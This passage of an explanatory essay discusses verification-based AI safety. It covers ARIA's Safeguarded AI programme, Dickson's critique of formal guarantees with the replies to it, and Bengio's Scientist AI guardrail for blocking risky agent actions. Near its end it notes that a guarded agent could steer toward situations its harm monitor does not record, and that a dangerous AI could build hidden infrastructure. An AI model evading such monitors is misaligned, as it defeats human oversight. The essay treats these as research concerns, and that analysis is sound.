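ARIA then dropped its planned second call for physical applications and moved the focus of its demonstrations to cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the first-phase projects, including one on pharmaceutical supply chains, will run to their scheduled end. Dalrymple remains a technical adviser, and Ammann has succeeded him as director. She writes that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient. ARIA is giving £22 million to eight new projects that will test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are correct.

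Grid balancing remains on the list of possible applications, but ARIA has dropped the call that might have funded a second phase of such work. ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress, not to the difficulty of modelling the world, but the change still moves the programme towards problems where the world model is smaller and level 3 specifications are more useful.

### Dickson's objection and the replies

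Andrew Dickson's main objection, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), is that proofs apply to symbols, not to the world. His example is the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars. Its engineers used formal verification to rule out certain failures caused by bugs in the onboard software, but no proof covered the landing itself. Dickson cites figures that about half of all Mars missions have failed and that software accounts for about 20% of the risk. Perfect software would therefore reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

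He also thinks that the most serious threats are too complex to model. To predict exactly how a new virus affects people, one would have to simulate a human body for years. In 2022 researchers simulated one unusually simple cell for 20 minutes, and a body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also have to start from an accurate description of the body.

One reader replied that Dickson was objecting to a proposal nobody made, because Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a synthesiser that can't make certain pathogens. A program can compare an order with a list without simulating anyone. But their paper also describes an AI that would verify, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful uses stays below a limit. Dickson's objection applies to this more ambitious example. Checking orders against a list avoids the objection only by moving the risk to the third term, since a dangerous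 sequence that isn't on the list would pass.

Dickson is less fair when he says that advocates mostly expect guaranteed failure rates of zero, since Dalrymple and colleagues explicitly allow guarantees that only limit the probability of failure. In response to the general worry about complexity, they say that a world model can include its own uncertainty, and that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, which a model at least makes explicit. They add that if an AI can plan reliably enough to be dangerous, sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This last argument is weaker, because a dangerous AI needs to predict only one route to success, while a verifier has to cover all of them with a model that people can inspect.

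Inexact models can still save many lives. Dalrymple and colleagues report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, compared with less than 0.4% per decade after engineers understood the theory better. Better materials probably helped too, and nobody has proved that a physical bridge will stand. The drop in collapses therefore supports using models to estimate risk, which Dickson accepts, more than it supports calling those estimates guarantees.

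Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the paper, answered Dickson in the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He argued that engineers don't have to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design new ones to be verifiable. He also thought that known physics covers everything in ordinary experience, and that AI would soon make proofs easy to produce. He focused on protecting infrastructure such as software, cryptography and the hardware that AI runs on.

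A commenter who favours verified software replied that it is much easier to prove that a program behaves as intended than to prove that it harms nothing else. A harmless-looking series of requests might trigger an unknown bug in somebody's database server, so a proof of harmlessness would have to cover that server's code. Another commenter doubted that physicists could derive how water freezes from fundamental theory without experiments. A third pointed out that a dangerous AI could build its own infrastructure in a hidden place, and Omohundro agreed that this problem was potentially huge.

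Both sides could agree on a verified firewall. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, another critic, broadly supports using AI to write verified tools but says this is no substitute for work on AI safety.

### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, who also co-wrote the 2024 framework, has pursued a version that estimates the probability of harm instead of proving its absence. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) call it Scientist AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. It would have no goals in the world. One part would generate theories to explain observations, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. As a guardrail, it would estimate how likely an agent's proposed action is to cause harm, and block the action if that probability exceeded a limit people had set.

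Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, work out how such a guardrail could be cautious when several theories fit the evidence. For each theory τ, they multiply its probability given the data D by the probability of harm it predicts for the action in context x:

P(τ | D) × P(harm | x, τ, D)

The guardrail then uses the harm probability from the theory with the highest product. Suppose there are three theories:

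| Theory | Probability of theory | Harm it predicts | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.001 | 0.0007 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.045 |

The average prediction, which is the sum of the products, is about 0.096. Theory B has the highest product, so the cautious estimate is 0.2. If the limit were 0.1, a guardrail that used the average would allow the action, and one that used the cautious estimate would block it.

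But if theory C is true, even 0.2 is far too low. Bengio and colleagues prove that the cautious estimate is at least as high as the true probability, but only once the system has enough data. The simplest version of the proof also assumes that the observations are independent and that the true theory is among those the system considers. In terms of the three-term limit, this approach is meant to reduce the risk of relying on one wrong model, but it does not remove that risk.

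The word "harm" brings in human concepts. The 2025 paper says that it appears impossible to state the difference between right and wrong formally without listing every case, and compares this with the difficulty of writing laws without loopholes. The 2024 paper doesn't require developers to write a safety rule, but they need a process that produces data about harm, and the paper leaves that process to future work. It mentions that a language model with knowledge of human preferences could make these judgements about harm, though perhaps unreliably.

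For surgery, those data would have to distinguish a patient who agreed freely from one who signed under pressure. A Scientist AI would model people in detail, so it could probably learn this distinction better than anyone could write it down. Bengio and colleagues want the AI to explain human behaviour instead of imitating it, so it might treat a doctor's statement that an operation was harmless as evidence about the doctor as well as the operation.

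This is the opposite of Kumar and Garrabrant's approach, because the system would contain a rich human model and rely on having no goals of its own. The agent it guards would still have goals, and Bengio and colleagues note that this agent could try to reach unusual situations in which harm occurs but the guardrail does not record it.
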